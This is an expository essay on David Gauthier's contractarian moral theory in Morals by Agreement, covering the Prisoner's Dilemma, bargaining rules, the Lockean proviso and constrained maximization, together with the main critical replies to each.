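# David Gauthier's Morals by Agreement: morality as a rational constraint

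## Why self-interested people would need morality, and why a perfect market would not

David Gauthier (1932–2023) was a Canadian philosopher who taught at the University of Toronto and, from 1980, at the University of Pittsburgh. His best-known book, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is a work of contractarianism, the view that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that each self-interested person has reason to make. This approach descends from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who justified government as a bargain among people who would otherwise live in a state of war. Gauthier applied the approach to morality. *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) quotes the book's stated aim, which is to vindicate the idea that morality consists of "rational, impartial constraints" on how people pursue what they want, not to argue for one moral code over another.

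Gauthier addresses a reader who has no prior moral commitments and wants to know why she should accept any limits on getting what she wants. An argument that could persuade her has to start from her own preferences and her ability to reason about how to satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* cites Anita Superson, who points out that Gauthier answers the sceptic who asks "why should I be moral?" but not one who denies that there are any moral truths, or one who behaves well and sees no need for moral motives.

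Gauthier's project began with a remark by the philosopher Kurt Baier, who proposed in 1958 that the whole point of morality is to overrule self-interest when everyone's following it would harm everyone. Gauthier wrote a paper on the conflict between moral and self-interested reasons and read it in Los Angeles, probably in November 1965. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, Gauthier (1983) recalled that the philosopher Howard Sobel took him aside afterwards, sketched a matrix and told him that he was talking about the Prisoner's Dilemma. At first this made him more pessimistic. In 1967 he wrote that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one, because considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. By the time he gave the lectures, he had decided that this was wrong.

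### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can shorten his sentence by informing on the other. In his lectures Gauthier also gave a version with coins. Two players each show heads or tails without knowing the other's choice, and they win or lose money as follows.

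| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | A gains $2, B gains $2 | A loses $3, B gains $3 |
| **A shows tails** | A gains $3, B loses $3 | A gains $1, B gains $1 |

The dollars here stand for utility, a numerical measure of how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. As on a temperature scale, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but the units are equal. Suppose each player cares only about her own winnings. If B shows heads, A gets $3 by showing tails and $2 by showing heads. If B shows tails, A gains $1 by showing tails and loses $3 by showing heads. So A shows tails. B reasons the same way, and each gets $1 when both could have had $2 by showing heads.

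In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, in which each choice is the best reply to the others. A pair of tails is the only equilibrium in this game, since from any other pair at least one player would gain by switching. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The lopsided outcomes are Pareto-optimal because the player who has lost $3 can recover only at the winner's expense. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out waste but does not require fairness.

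The same structure appears in larger groups. Gauthier adapted an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin in which each of ten people can contribute $5 to buy one unit of a public good, meaning a good that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. Each unit is worth $1 to each of the ten. If all contribute, the group spends $50 and receives $100 worth of benefit, so each person gains $5. Suppose *n* of the others contribute. If the remaining person also contributes, she receives *n* + 1 dollars' worth of benefit and pays $5, which leaves her with *n* − 4 dollars. If she abstains, she keeps *n* dollars. Abstaining is better by $4 however many others contribute, so everyone abstains and gets nothing.

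Gauthier did not think the abstainers had been foolish. The economist Mancur Olson had shown in the 1960s that a group of rational people need not do as well for itself as it could. Gauthier thought it equally mistaken to infer from a group's failure that any member had chosen badly. Each abstainer can truthfully reply that she took the best option open to her and that she missed out on more because of what the other nine did. Anyone who argues that self-interest defeats itself has to show the individual that she loses by her own way of choosing.

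Hobbes's remedy was to change the payoffs. If a sovereign fines every abstainer more than $4, contributing becomes the better choice, which solves the problem but requires maintaining a sovereign. Gauthier classed this as an external constraint because it changes a person's options or their payoffs but leaves her as self-interested as before. On his account, morality is an internal constraint. It leaves her options and their values unchanged but can keep her from choosing the option she ranks highest. His case for adopting such a constraint rests on the claim that people disposed to cooperate with other cooperators find opportunities that others do not.

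The economist Ken Binmore objects that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model of human cooperation. People mostly deal with the same partners repeatedly, and in a repeated game the prospect of losing future cooperation can make cooperating an equilibrium without morality. The philosopher Steven Kuhn has defended Gauthier's use of the dilemma. Gauthier's lectures offer part of a possible defence. He meant his argument to cover even a person who knows she will face such a conflict only once in her life and has no reputation to protect. He also treated the dilemma as the simplest case of a wider conflict between equilibrium and Pareto-optimality, and he allowed that most real cases, unlike the dilemma, offer many ways of cooperating.

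If Binmore is right, self-interested people would need morality in fewer situations. When partners meet often and can spot a cheat, self-interest may well be enough to keep them cooperating. Repetition is less clearly helpful with pollution or tax evasion, two of Gauthier's examples, because one person's contribution is too small for others to notice and respond to.

### The morally free zone

If people need morality because equilibrium and Pareto-optimality can conflict, they would not need it where the two coincide. Economists had already described such a case in perfect competition, an idealised market in which each person's pursuit of her own gain leads to an equilibrium that is also Pareto-optimal. Gauthier called this market a "morally free zone" in the market chapter of the 1986 book.

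Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, set out the conditions of a perfect market. Each person owns factors of production, such as her labour or her land, and may use them as she pleases. All goods are private, like food, so only one person can consume each unit. No one's utility depends on anyone else's. There are no externalities, meaning effects on people who did not choose to take part in a transaction. Everyone knows the prices, and no single buyer or seller can change them.

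That last condition matters because it removes the guessing that makes the coin game hard. Gauthier illustrated the difference with Jane, who wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian's attendance depends on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate a fact about the world. If Brian wants to go only when Jane is there, each has to guess what the other is guessing. A trader in a perfect market is in the first situation. She treats prices as given and does the best she can, as Robinson Crusoe would alone on his island, and no other outcome would be better for everyone.

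Gauthier saw that showing the market to be optimal would not be enough, because a moralist could reply that an efficient outcome may still be wrong. So he also asked whether anyone in the market could complain that it was partial, and he thought no one could. Nobody acts under compulsion, and each person's income equals what she adds to total output. Because there are no externalities, there are no free-riders, such as a shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that others paid for, and no parasites, such as a factory owner who saves money by discharging waste gas into air that others breathe. Any moral constraint would therefore take from somebody a benefit whose full cost she had already paid, and would create the partiality that morality is supposed to correct.

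Gauthier's claim applies only to perfect markets, and he did not think that actual economies are perfect markets. He criticised the early defenders of laissez-faire for overlooking how common external effects are. He would not even say with confidence that market societies come closer to the ideal than other societies do.

The argument also does not justify anyone's holdings. Different starting holdings lead to different Pareto-optimal market outcomes, so the outcome is fair only if the starting holdings were. Gauthier took a first step toward justifying these by defining a person's basic endowment as what she can use and nobody else could use in her absence, which amounts to her own bodily and mental powers. A separate principle, the Lockean proviso, covers how she may come to own anything further.

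Gauthier also admitted a gap in his argument. Some people with scarce talents earn more than it would take to get them to work, and economists call the excess rent. His example was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who filled arenas that were usually half empty and whose salary reflected it. Gauthier did not think that rent made morality necessary in the market, but he described the problem as unfinished business and told his critics to look there for an objection. Another objection may be that he assumes, almost in passing, that traders do not steal or cheat. Purely self-interested traders would do both whenever it benefited them. Trading within the market needs no moral constraint partly because Gauthier, following Adam Smith, makes respect for property and contract a precondition of the market.

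Another criticism, made by Mullins in 2016, is that Gauthier's two tests for when morality arises are inconsistent. Gauthier in effect says that it arises when equilibrium fails to be optimal, and also that it arises when the market fails. A small change to the lighthouse example shows how these tests can conflict. Suppose that one shipowner gains enough from a lighthouse to pay for it alone, and that nobody has any use for a second. She builds it and the others use it for nothing. Everyone has made a best reply to everyone else, and no one could do better without someone doing worse, so by the optimality test morality is not needed. Yet there is an externality, so the market has failed, and Gauthier regards free-riding as incompatible with the impartiality that morality demands. He wrote only that externalities "typically" break the link between equilibrium and optimality, which allows for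 exceptions like this one. If the optimality test decides the matter, his theory gives no moral objection to free-riders who do no damage. If market failure decides it, morality also covers who pays for what, and a self-interested person needs some further reason to care about that.

### Bargainers who know who they are

Once people need constraints, they have to settle on which ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls proposed that principles of justice are those rational people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, interests or place in society. Rawls called the theory of justice a part of the theory of rational choice. Gauthier borrowed the phrase but changed its meaning. Behind the veil, everyone is in the same position and has nothing to bargain with, so one representative can choose for all. Gauthier saw this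 as one person's decision under extreme uncertainty, which left out the interaction between different people that makes morality necessary.

Gauthier's parties know their abilities and what they want, and each seeks the most favourable terms the others will accept. They are still idealised in some ways. They bargain as if before society existed, each bringing only her natural assets, so that no one can exploit inherited privilege. Each is also represented by a perfectly rational version of herself, which removes differences in negotiating skill. Rawls had warned that bargaining without a veil of ignorance would give to each "according to his threat advantage". Gauthier's bargaining rule and proviso are meant to avoid that result without hiding any information from the parties.

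Gauthier accepted the risk because he wanted to answer the sceptic. Principles that I would choose if I did not know who I was may be admirable, but it is unclear why they should bind me when I do know. In *Non-tuism*, Hubin (1991) quotes Gauthier's complaint that theorists who have people choose principles in special circumstances "fail to establish the rationality of actual compliance".

### Taking no interest in one another's interests

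Hubin quotes the complaint because he thinks it also applies to Gauthier. Gauthier's bargainers know everything about themselves, but he assumes they take no interest in one another's interests. He calls this mutual unconcern, or "non-tuism", a term from the economist Philip Wicksteed. A weak version is enough for the market, in which people are indifferent only to those they trade with, so a father can still haggle with a grocer for his children's sake.

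Gauthier made the assumption to find out whether people could cooperate without affection, not to describe human nature. In the 1982 paper, he wrote that people care about family and friends but little about strangers, which is why many societies have found it hard to cooperate beyond kin. He also agreed with Immanuel Kant that moral demands should hold whatever a person feels, so that nobody can escape them by pleading a lack of sympathy.

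Hubin replies that an agreement among indifferent people gives no reason for compliance to people who are not indifferent. Someone who would rather see her neighbour comfortable than have a little more herself may find nothing attractive in terms she would have negotiated if she did not care about her neighbour. In 1988, answering similar criticism from the philosopher Christopher Morris, Gauthier had already offered to reduce the role of non-tuism, the assumption that people are indifferent to one another's interests, but he called the change provisional and hoped that a less radical one would do. Hubin argues that only dropping the assumption altogether is consistent with the aim of showing actual people that morality serves their actual preferences.

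He also finds the assumption unclear. If I want to earn more than you, my desire is competitive, but it concerns our incomes and need not involve any view about how satisfied you are. Jan Narveson, a contractarian sympathetic to Gauthier, thought that such desires must be excluded or there would be nothing to bargain over. Hubin disagrees, because two rivals who each want both the higher income and the more advanced degrees can still strike a deal if one cares more about the money and the other about the degrees.

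Dimock (1999), in *Defending Non-Tuism*, takes the other side. She suggests that people do better to keep their concern for others out of the bargain, not that they would be better off without it. If a woman's pleasure in her husband's gains counts as a gain to her, he can take more of what they produce together and point to her pleasure as her share. Dimock regards this as a particular danger for women because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most cultures train them from childhood to put the well-being of others before their own.

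Dimock cannot object that the arrangement is unfair, because fairness is supposed to result from the bargain. She needs to show that the woman loses by the woman's own standards, and she accepts that one popular argument, Gauthier's suggestion that counting affection counts the loved one's preferences twice, fails to show this. Following her commentator Bob Bright, she answers that in a rational bargain any relative advantage this gave the loved one would have to be matched by one for everybody else. The main remaining ground for the assumption is exploitation, which is a good ground for anybody who would resent being used. It is harder to see what Dimock can say to a woman who has considered the arrangement and still prefers it, since her preferences are the only standard the theory allows.

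## How the gains of cooperation are to be shared, and from what starting point

People can usually cooperate on many different terms, all of them better for everyone than working alone, so they agree that they should cooperate but disagree about who gets what. Gauthier's bargainers need a rule for dividing the cooperative surplus, which is what they produce together beyond what they would have without cooperation. They also need to settle what each would have without cooperation, which Gauthier called the initial bargaining position, because each person keeps that amount whatever the bargain.

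### The bargaining rule

Each party opens by claiming the most she could get without driving the others away. These claims add up to more than there is to share, so somebody has to concede. Gauthier measured a concession as a proportion of what the person making it had at stake:

relative concession = (best possible claim − what one gets) ÷ (best possible claim − initial bargaining position)

A person who gets her whole claim concedes 0, and one who gains nothing from cooperating concedes 1. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. (His later principle, maximin proportionate gain, works from gains instead of concessions.)

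Using proportions avoids the need to compare units of utility between people. These units are arbitrary, so nobody can say whether Ann loses more or less than Bob when each loses ten units. If Ann's utility is measured in units half the size, the numerator and denominator of her relative concession both double, and the ratio stays the same.

Gauthier's argument for the rule assumes that everyone prefers some agreement to none and wants to concede as little as possible. Suppose one proposal requires Ann to concede two thirds of her possible gain, while another requires no one to concede more than half. Ann can reasonably refuse the first, since under it she would give up proportionally more than anyone needs to. The others are as rational as Ann and can refuse on the same grounds, so no one will concede proportionally more than she would expect of another rational person. They can therefore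 agree only on the proposal that keeps the largest concession as low as possible.

Suppose that Ann makes 20 working alone, Bob makes 40, and together they make 120. Treat these amounts as utility. Ann can claim at most 80, because Bob would leave if he got less than 40. By the same reasoning, Bob can claim at most 100. If Ann gets 50 and Bob gets 70, each concedes 30 of the 60 they stood to gain, or one half. Any other division would make one of them concede more. Now suppose that Bob takes 10 from Ann before they bargain.

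| | Starting positions (Ann, Bob) | Best claims (Ann, Bob) | Result (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob takes nothing | 20, 40 | 80, 100 | 50, 70 |
| Bob first takes 10 | 10, 50 | 70, 110 | 40, 80 |

Bob and Ann each still concede one half, but Bob ends up 10 better off and Ann 10 worse off. Because the rule divides only the surplus, the effect of the theft carries over into the result. Gauthier therefore needed a separate account of what people may bring to the bargain.

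In the 1986 book he also applied the rule to rent, the extra income that scarce talents earn, which he treated as a surplus to be shared. He assumed that redistributing rent would not affect how the market works. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) objects that rent helps to allocate scarce talents. In its example, the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain would play for about $30,000 but could earn $250,000. If he may keep only the lower sum, fans in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport would all be willing to pay it, and the price would no longer help to determine where he plays.

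### Nash's rule and the assumption of symmetry

The mathematician John Nash had proposed a different solution in 1950, which was to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their starting positions. For Ann and Bob this also gives 50 and 70, since two gains of 30 have a larger product than any other pair adding up to 60.

The rules give different results if one party's possible gains have a lower cap. Suppose Ann cannot get more than 50 in all from the venture. Nash's solution still gives Ann 50 and Bob 70. But 50 is now Ann's best possible claim, so on this division she concedes nothing while Bob concedes half of his possible gain. Gauthier's rule gives Ann 40 and Bob 80, and each concedes one third. A defender of Nash can say that the cap should make no difference, because it only removed options that nobody was going to choose. A defender of Gauthier can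 answer that how much a person gives up depends on how much she could have had. Both replies are sensible, and it is hard to see how self-interest alone could decide between them.

Binmore, who preferred Nash's solution, could support it with models of haggling. In these models, two self-interested people take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. The division they reach approaches Nash's as the time between offers shrinks. This gives Nash's solution a strategic basis that Gauthier's rule lacks. But the result depends on the bargaining procedure, and Gauthier's idealised bargain specifies no such procedure.

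Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that both solutions fail because they rely on symmetry, the condition that if a bargaining problem looks the same from both sides, both parties must get the same. Thrasher considers this a substantive constraint that does not follow from rationality. Theorists need it to reach a single answer, but by adding it they give up the aim of deriving justice from rational choice.

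A simple game supports the charge. Ann and Bob each write down a demand. If the demands add up to no more than 120, both get what they asked for, and otherwise each gets only what they make alone. If Bob demands 75, Ann's best reply is 45, and if Ann demands 45, Bob's best reply is 75. The same holds for every division of the 120 that leaves both better off than working alone, so we cannot conclude that they will settle on 50 and 70 just from knowing that both are perfectly rational.

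In a related criticism, Lehning had called it ad hoc for Gauthier to equalize bargaining skill but no other natural talent, since bargaining skill is surely a mental capacity like the rest.

In reply to these worries, Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the Impartiality of the Social Contract*, offers a derivation of symmetry without moral assumptions. She argues that the worries can be answered once it is clear what question contractarians are asking. If her derivation works, Ann and Bob can divide their surplus equally without any premise about fairness. It would not decide between Gauthier's rule and Nash's, since both satisfy symmetry.

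### The Lockean proviso

John Locke held in the seventeenth century that a person could come to own part of nature by working on it, provided she left "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, named this condition the Lockean proviso in 1974 and read it as a ban on making others worse off by acquiring things. *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights* (Saar, 2021) explains that Gauthier thought an absolute ban too severe. Sometimes a person can avoid worsening another's situation only by worsening her own, and people who are indifferent to one another's interests have no reason to do that. Gauthier's version, which Lehning quotes, "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another".

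To apply the proviso, Gauthier compared a person's situation with what she could expect if the other party were absent. If I push a woman into a river, she is worse off than if I had not been there. The proviso does not require me to rescue a woman who has already fallen in, because she would be in the water even if I were absent. By walking past, I fail to better her situation but do not worsen it.

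In the example above, the proviso rules out Bob's theft because it leaves Ann with 10, when she would have 20 without him, and gives Bob 50, when he would have 40 without her. So they must bargain from 20 and 40.

The same comparison explains the exception for avoiding a loss to oneself. Gauthier imagined a self-sufficient Columbus who joins the native inhabitants in using their common land and makes them worse off by crowding them. As the 1992 article on rent recounts, this Columbus does not violate the proviso, because he gains nothing he would not have had on empty land. The exception can be harsh. If an island grows only as much fruit as one person would eat, the stronger of two castaways may take all of it, since he is then no better off than he would have been alone.

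Gauthier derived a set of individual rights from the proviso, using a test that Saar sets out. Ann has a right to do something if doing it does not violate the proviso and Bob would violate the proviso by interfering. By this test, Ann has a right to her basic endowment, which is her bodily and mental powers, because she takes no advantage of Bob by using them, but he would gain at her expense if he forced her to work for him.

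A person's right to what she makes is weaker at this stage. Anyone who takes it must compensate her fully, so that she suffers no net loss, but need not pay her what it would fetch on a market. Exclusive ownership of land comes later and needs a further argument. When everyone works a common field, each grows what she needs, but people with secure plots can specialise and trade, which Gauthier thought could benefit everyone. None of these steps requires equality, and Gauthier expected people with different abilities to come to the bargain with unequal holdings.

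### Masters, slaves and narrow compliance

Gauthier still has to show why a self-interested person would respect the proviso. His answer begins with a story about a society of masters and slaves, which Saar retells. The masters spend heavily on forcing the slaves to work, and the slaves suffer from the force. The masters realise that both groups would be better off if the slaves agreed to serve voluntarily, because the masters could save the cost of coercion and spend some of the savings on better conditions for the slaves. So they abolish slavery and propose an agreement under which the former slaves will continue to serve them.

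Gauthier thought that the former slaves would not keep the deal. The terms looked acceptable only because the alternative was the whip, and once the masters had put it away, the former slaves would have no reason to go on serving. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes the book's summary of the victim's response to such a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply".

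The economist James Buchanan objected that the masters can always go back to coercion. If the former slaves know this, they may do better to keep even an unfair agreement than to break it. In reply, Gauthier distinguishes two dispositions. A broadly compliant person will cooperate on any terms that leave her better off than no cooperation, while a narrowly compliant person will cooperate only on terms that come reasonably close to satisfying both the proviso and the bargaining rule.

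Narrow compliance can make predation unprofitable. If Ann is broadly compliant, Bob gains by robbing her first, because he can then bargain for 80 instead of 70. If she is narrowly compliant and Bob knows it, he must either return the 10 he stole to get her cooperation or keep it and stay at 50. Either way, he does no better than the 70 he could have got by bargaining honestly.

Gauthier also argued that only narrow compliance is a disposition that everyone could rationally have. If Ann is broadly compliant, Bob does better to hold out for more, so they would not both choose broad compliance. If Bob insists on more than his fair share, he succeeds only if Ann accepts less than hers. When both are narrowly compliant, neither depends on the other accepting less than a fair share. This argument relies heavily on the assumption that the parties are equally rational, as does the bargaining rule.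 The philosopher Gilbert Harman criticised Gauthier's use of that assumption.

Narrow compliance works best against someone who has not yet used force and wants willing partners. The masters in Buchanan's example already rule by force. If Bob keeps the 10 and refuses to budge, Ann gets 10 by standing firm and 40 by giving in. Her refusal makes sense only if it can be rational to act on a disposition even when doing so leaves one worse off at the time. Gauthier also has to show this to defend keeping agreements.

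### Whether the proviso is a moral premise

In the 1986 book, Gauthier warned that the phrase "morals by agreement" could mislead, because individual rights are a starting point for the agreement, not a result of it. Lehning finds this odd in a contractarian theory. Assumptions about rights are moral assumptions, and everything that follows in Gauthier's theory depends on them. Lehning suggests that the theory would be stronger with two agreements, one to settle people's rights and another to divide the surplus.

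Gauthier offered a second argument for the proviso. He imagined an ideal actor who knows that she is a particular person with particular talents, but not which one. She wants only to advance her own interests, but because she could be anybody, she can choose only principles that benefit everyone. Gauthier thought these would include the proviso. Lehning replies that both arguments come closer to begging the question than to proving the proviso.

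The argument from narrow compliance is better than Lehning allows, since it gives people who are not yet moral a reason to discourage predators. But it does not establish Gauthier's particular baseline. Ann needs some limit on what Bob can gain by force, and she could base that limit on something other than how each would have fared without the other. Rawls doubted that it makes sense to compare what people have in society with what they would have had outside it.

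In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016), a fellow contractarian, attacks Gauthier's baseline. He agrees that it would be irrational to comply with a distribution that leaves one worse off, but he measures "worse off" against what would happen if the parties failed to agree, whereas Gauthier measures it against a world in which they never met. Viminitz's position is close to Buchanan's, and it fits more easily with self-interest. People deciding whether to accept an offer normally ask what they will have if they refuse it, and Bob's non-existence is not one of Ann's options. But Viminitz's baseline brings back the threat advantage that Gauthier had hoped to exclude. If Bob will keep the 10 unless they reach a deal, the starting point becomes 10 and 50, and the bargaining rule then gives 40 and 80.

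Narveson's defence of the contractarian project counts against this result. In *Social Contract* (2016), he holds that morality consists of rules for everyone everywhere, and that the only rational basis for such rules is that everyone, given their circumstances, would agree to them. A rule that rewarded whoever struck first would have trouble meeting that standard, because nobody could count on always striking first. In *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), Narveson had treated the ban on force as itself part of the agreement. Without restrictions, people would make one another's lives far worse, so they all have reason to accept limits on the conduct that has this effect.

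This comes close to the first of Lehning's two agreements and relies less on a prior moral premise. It also exposes an ambiguity in Gauthier's account, which the 1992 article points out. Gauthier usually presented the ban on taking advantage as a condition that people must accept before they can agree on anything. Elsewhere he counted a pact not to attack one another as a form of cooperation, which would make the ban a product of agreement. But Narveson's version creates a problem for Gauthier. If people agree to stop fighting because they would fare badly otherwise, those who would fare less badly can hold out for better terms, which makes Viminitz's baseline relevant again.

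### People and animals with nothing to offer

Whichever baseline is right, the proviso protects only potential partners in cooperation. Gauthier wrote in the 1986 book that "without the prospect of agreement and society, there would be no morality", and he accepted that people who cannot contribute to mutual benefit fall outside morality, as do animals. Some severely disabled people have nothing to offer that others want and cannot threaten them. The theory seems to imply that nobody owes these people anything, even restraint from cruelty. The philosopher Eva Kittay adds that a contract would tend to underestimate the needs of those who care for them.

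The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to include more people in the contract. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that the contract would exclude far fewer people than critics suppose. In his view, carers can bargain for themselves, and many disabled people already contribute. Others could contribute with rehabilitation or changes to their surroundings, which would pay for themselves by bringing in more cooperators. For people who still could not contribute, Becker proposed social insurance that guarantees decent care to anyone who comes to need it.

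Self-interested people have good reason to insure against future disability, but those who are healthy now have less to fear than those who are already ill and will not want to pay the same premiums. They would agree to equal premiums only if nobody knew their own condition, but Gauthier's bargainers know theirs. Someone born with a severe disability would be asking to join the scheme after the event it insures against had already happened.

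Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, also writing in 2005, questioned whether bargaining has to be adversarial. On their view, a contract works by building trust, and the more widely people trust one another, the less enforcement they need. People who depend on others for care are especially vulnerable to betrayal. When they trust their carers despite this risk, they contribute by helping to create a climate that benefits everyone. Silvers and Francis identify a real benefit that a count of goods and services would miss. But their argument assumes that people who learn to cooperate lose the inclination to cheat even when cheating would benefit them, which many critics of contractarianism doubt. It also does little for anyone whose impairment prevents them from forming trust.

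Animals are harder to include, because they cannot make agreements and many offer humans nothing in return for restraint. Andrew Cohen suggested that they could gain moral standing through somebody else's contract. A man might refuse to cooperate with his neighbour unless she recognises duties to his dog. If she agrees and then harms the dog, she wrongs it as well as its owner.

Julia Tanner objected that this makes an animal's standing depend on whether people happen to care about it, and whether they still care when protecting it becomes inconvenient. A dog without an owner might get nothing, as might a disabled person with no one to insist on her behalf. Cohen's bargainers must also be able to press for the interests of others, which Gauthier's assumption of non-tuism was meant to keep out of the bargain.

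## Why keep an agreement when breaking it pays

Bargainers who have found fair terms still have to keep them, and each would often do better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes discusses a character he calls the Foole, who admits that breaking a covenant is unjust but asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable, since each man has reason to pursue his own good. Hobbes relied on a sovereign to punish such breaches, but he also replied that nobody would knowingly admit such a man to a society formed for mutual defence. Gauthier built on this reply. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Gauthier's aim as giving the Foole a moral answer instead of a political one.

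### Two dispositions

A straightforward maximizer, such as the Foole, always chooses whatever best serves her own utility, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates on fair terms with those she expects to cooperate, and otherwise maximizes her own utility. She is hard to exploit because she defects whenever she expects others to defect and, being narrowly compliant, rejects terms that are far from fair.

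A constrained maximizer would not cheat even if nobody could find out, unlike an egoist who keeps promises only to protect her reputation. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes a passage in which Gauthier accepts that a constrained maximizer may have to act in ways that leave her worse off than if she had never joined the agreement. For example, a member of a mutual insurance scheme who never has a loss still has to pay her share.

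In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a person a better outcome whatever her partner does, which seems to favor the Foole's policy. Gauthier replied in his lectures that this comparison treats the partner's choice as fixed, when it may depend on what kind of person the partner takes her to be. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximizers will cooperate with each other, but nobody will cooperate with a straightforward maximizer. She therefore has worse opportunities than they do, even though she makes the most of each one.

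A self-interested person who could choose her disposition would therefore choose constraint, a choice Gauthier called the egoist's "last act as an egoist". He then concluded that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when cheating would benefit her more.

The argument holds even for a single encounter, provided her partner can tell beforehand what she is like. It also does not require anyone to deliberately choose a disposition. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier used the imagined choice to test which disposition best serves a person's interests.

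### How well people must be able to read one another

Gauthier assumed that real people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. If people were completely opaque, the Foole would be right, since his disposition could not affect how others treated him.

To work out when constraint is advantageous, Gauthier set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Each person gets u″ from mutual cooperation and u′ from mutual defection, where 0 < u′ < u″ < 1. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, there is a probability *p* that they recognize each other and cooperate. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, there is a probability *q* that she mistakes him for a cooperator and he exploits her. In all other cases both people defect.

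| | Meets a constrained maximizer (probability *r*) | Meets a straightforward maximizer (probability 1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer gets** | u″ with probability *p*, otherwise u′ | 0 with probability *q*, otherwise u′ |
| **Straightforward maximizer gets** | 1 with probability *q*, otherwise u′ | u′ |

Each person can count on u′ as a starting point. Adding the expected gains and subtracting the expected losses gives:

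constrained maximizer: u′ + *rp*(u″ − u′) − (1 − *r*)*q*u′

straightforward maximizer: u′ + *rq*(1 − u′)

The first is larger than the second when

*p*/*q* > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − *r*)u′/[*r*(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right compares what a person gains by exploiting a cooperator with what she gains by cooperating. The second reflects the risk of being exploited, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

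Suppose that u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers. The right-hand side is then 2 + 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.42 and a straightforward maximizer about 0.37. If *q* rises to 0.3, the constrained maximizer's expectation falls to about 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer's rises to about 0.43.

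Whether constraint pays is therefore partly an empirical question. Sugden notes that Gauthier supported his answer with informal speculation about how translucent people are and how many of them are constrained maximizers. In *Translucent Players*, the game theorists Capraro and Halpern (2016) use translucency to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more money. But they assume translucency rather than measure how well people read one another, so we cannot tell from their model whether *p* is large enough compared with *q*.

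Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, which could happen between two constrained maximizers if only one recognized the other. He also objects, more basically, that the argument works only for a single chooser entering a population of people who simply follow rules. Gauthier let each person treat everyone else's disposition as fixed, but if everybody is choosing, *r* depends on what they choose.

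With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1 in the formula, constraint pays only if more than a fifth of the population are already constrained maximizers. Below that share, each person does better as a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier accepted that constraint would therefore not pay in a population of Fooles. He addressed his argument to people who already live among reasonably just neighbours, and it does not explain how the first cooperators could have done well.

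### From the disposition to the act

Even if constraint is the best disposition to have, acting on it may still be irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. A critic can say the same about a constrained maximizer who passes up a chance to cheat.

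MacIntosh argues that Gauthier wavers between two ideas of what a disposition is. It might be a mechanism, like an unbreakable habit, that makes Ann cooperate whatever she wants at the time. This would explain her cooperation but give her no reason for it, and it is doubtful that she would be acting voluntarily. Suppose that Bob moves first and has already cooperated. Ann's disposition has now secured the benefit she acquired it for, so by the same reasoning she should drop it if she could. She might have wanted it to be permanent when she acquired it, because otherwise Bob would not have trusted her, but that does not make it rational to act on it now.

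Gauthier replied that rationality should be tested first in dispositions, and that particular choices should be judged by the dispositions they come from. The philosopher Richmond Campbell defended this order by arguing that people who maximize utility in each separate choice end up with less utility, so that standard fails by its own measure. MacIntosh answered that Gauthier's order approves of choices that do not maximize utility. It also fits badly with Gauthier's own statement that rational choice aims to satisfy a person's present preferences.

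MacIntosh prefers to think of the disposition as a change in what a person wants. Ann comes to prefer cooperating with people who share this preference, strongly enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. She had a self-interested reason to acquire the preference, since it attracts partners. Once she has it, she most wants to keep the agreement, so there is no gap between disposition and act.

This is a more natural account of why a decent person keeps her word, but accepting it would create a problem for Gauthier, because Ann would no longer be constraining her pursuit of what she wants. She would be a straightforward maximizer with different wants. The account also assumes that people can change their preferences because doing so would be useful. MacIntosh accepts that some people may be unable to. They could still acquire a mechanism that made them cooperate, but their cooperation would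 then be irrational.

Threats raise the same difficulty. In a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier argued that if a government does best by sincerely intending to retaliate, then retaliating after an attack is rational. By then the threat has failed, and carrying it out can only kill more people. The philosopher Mark Vorobej criticized this argument in 1986, and MacIntosh likens the criticism to the point about Ann, who would do better to drop her disposition once it had served its purpose.

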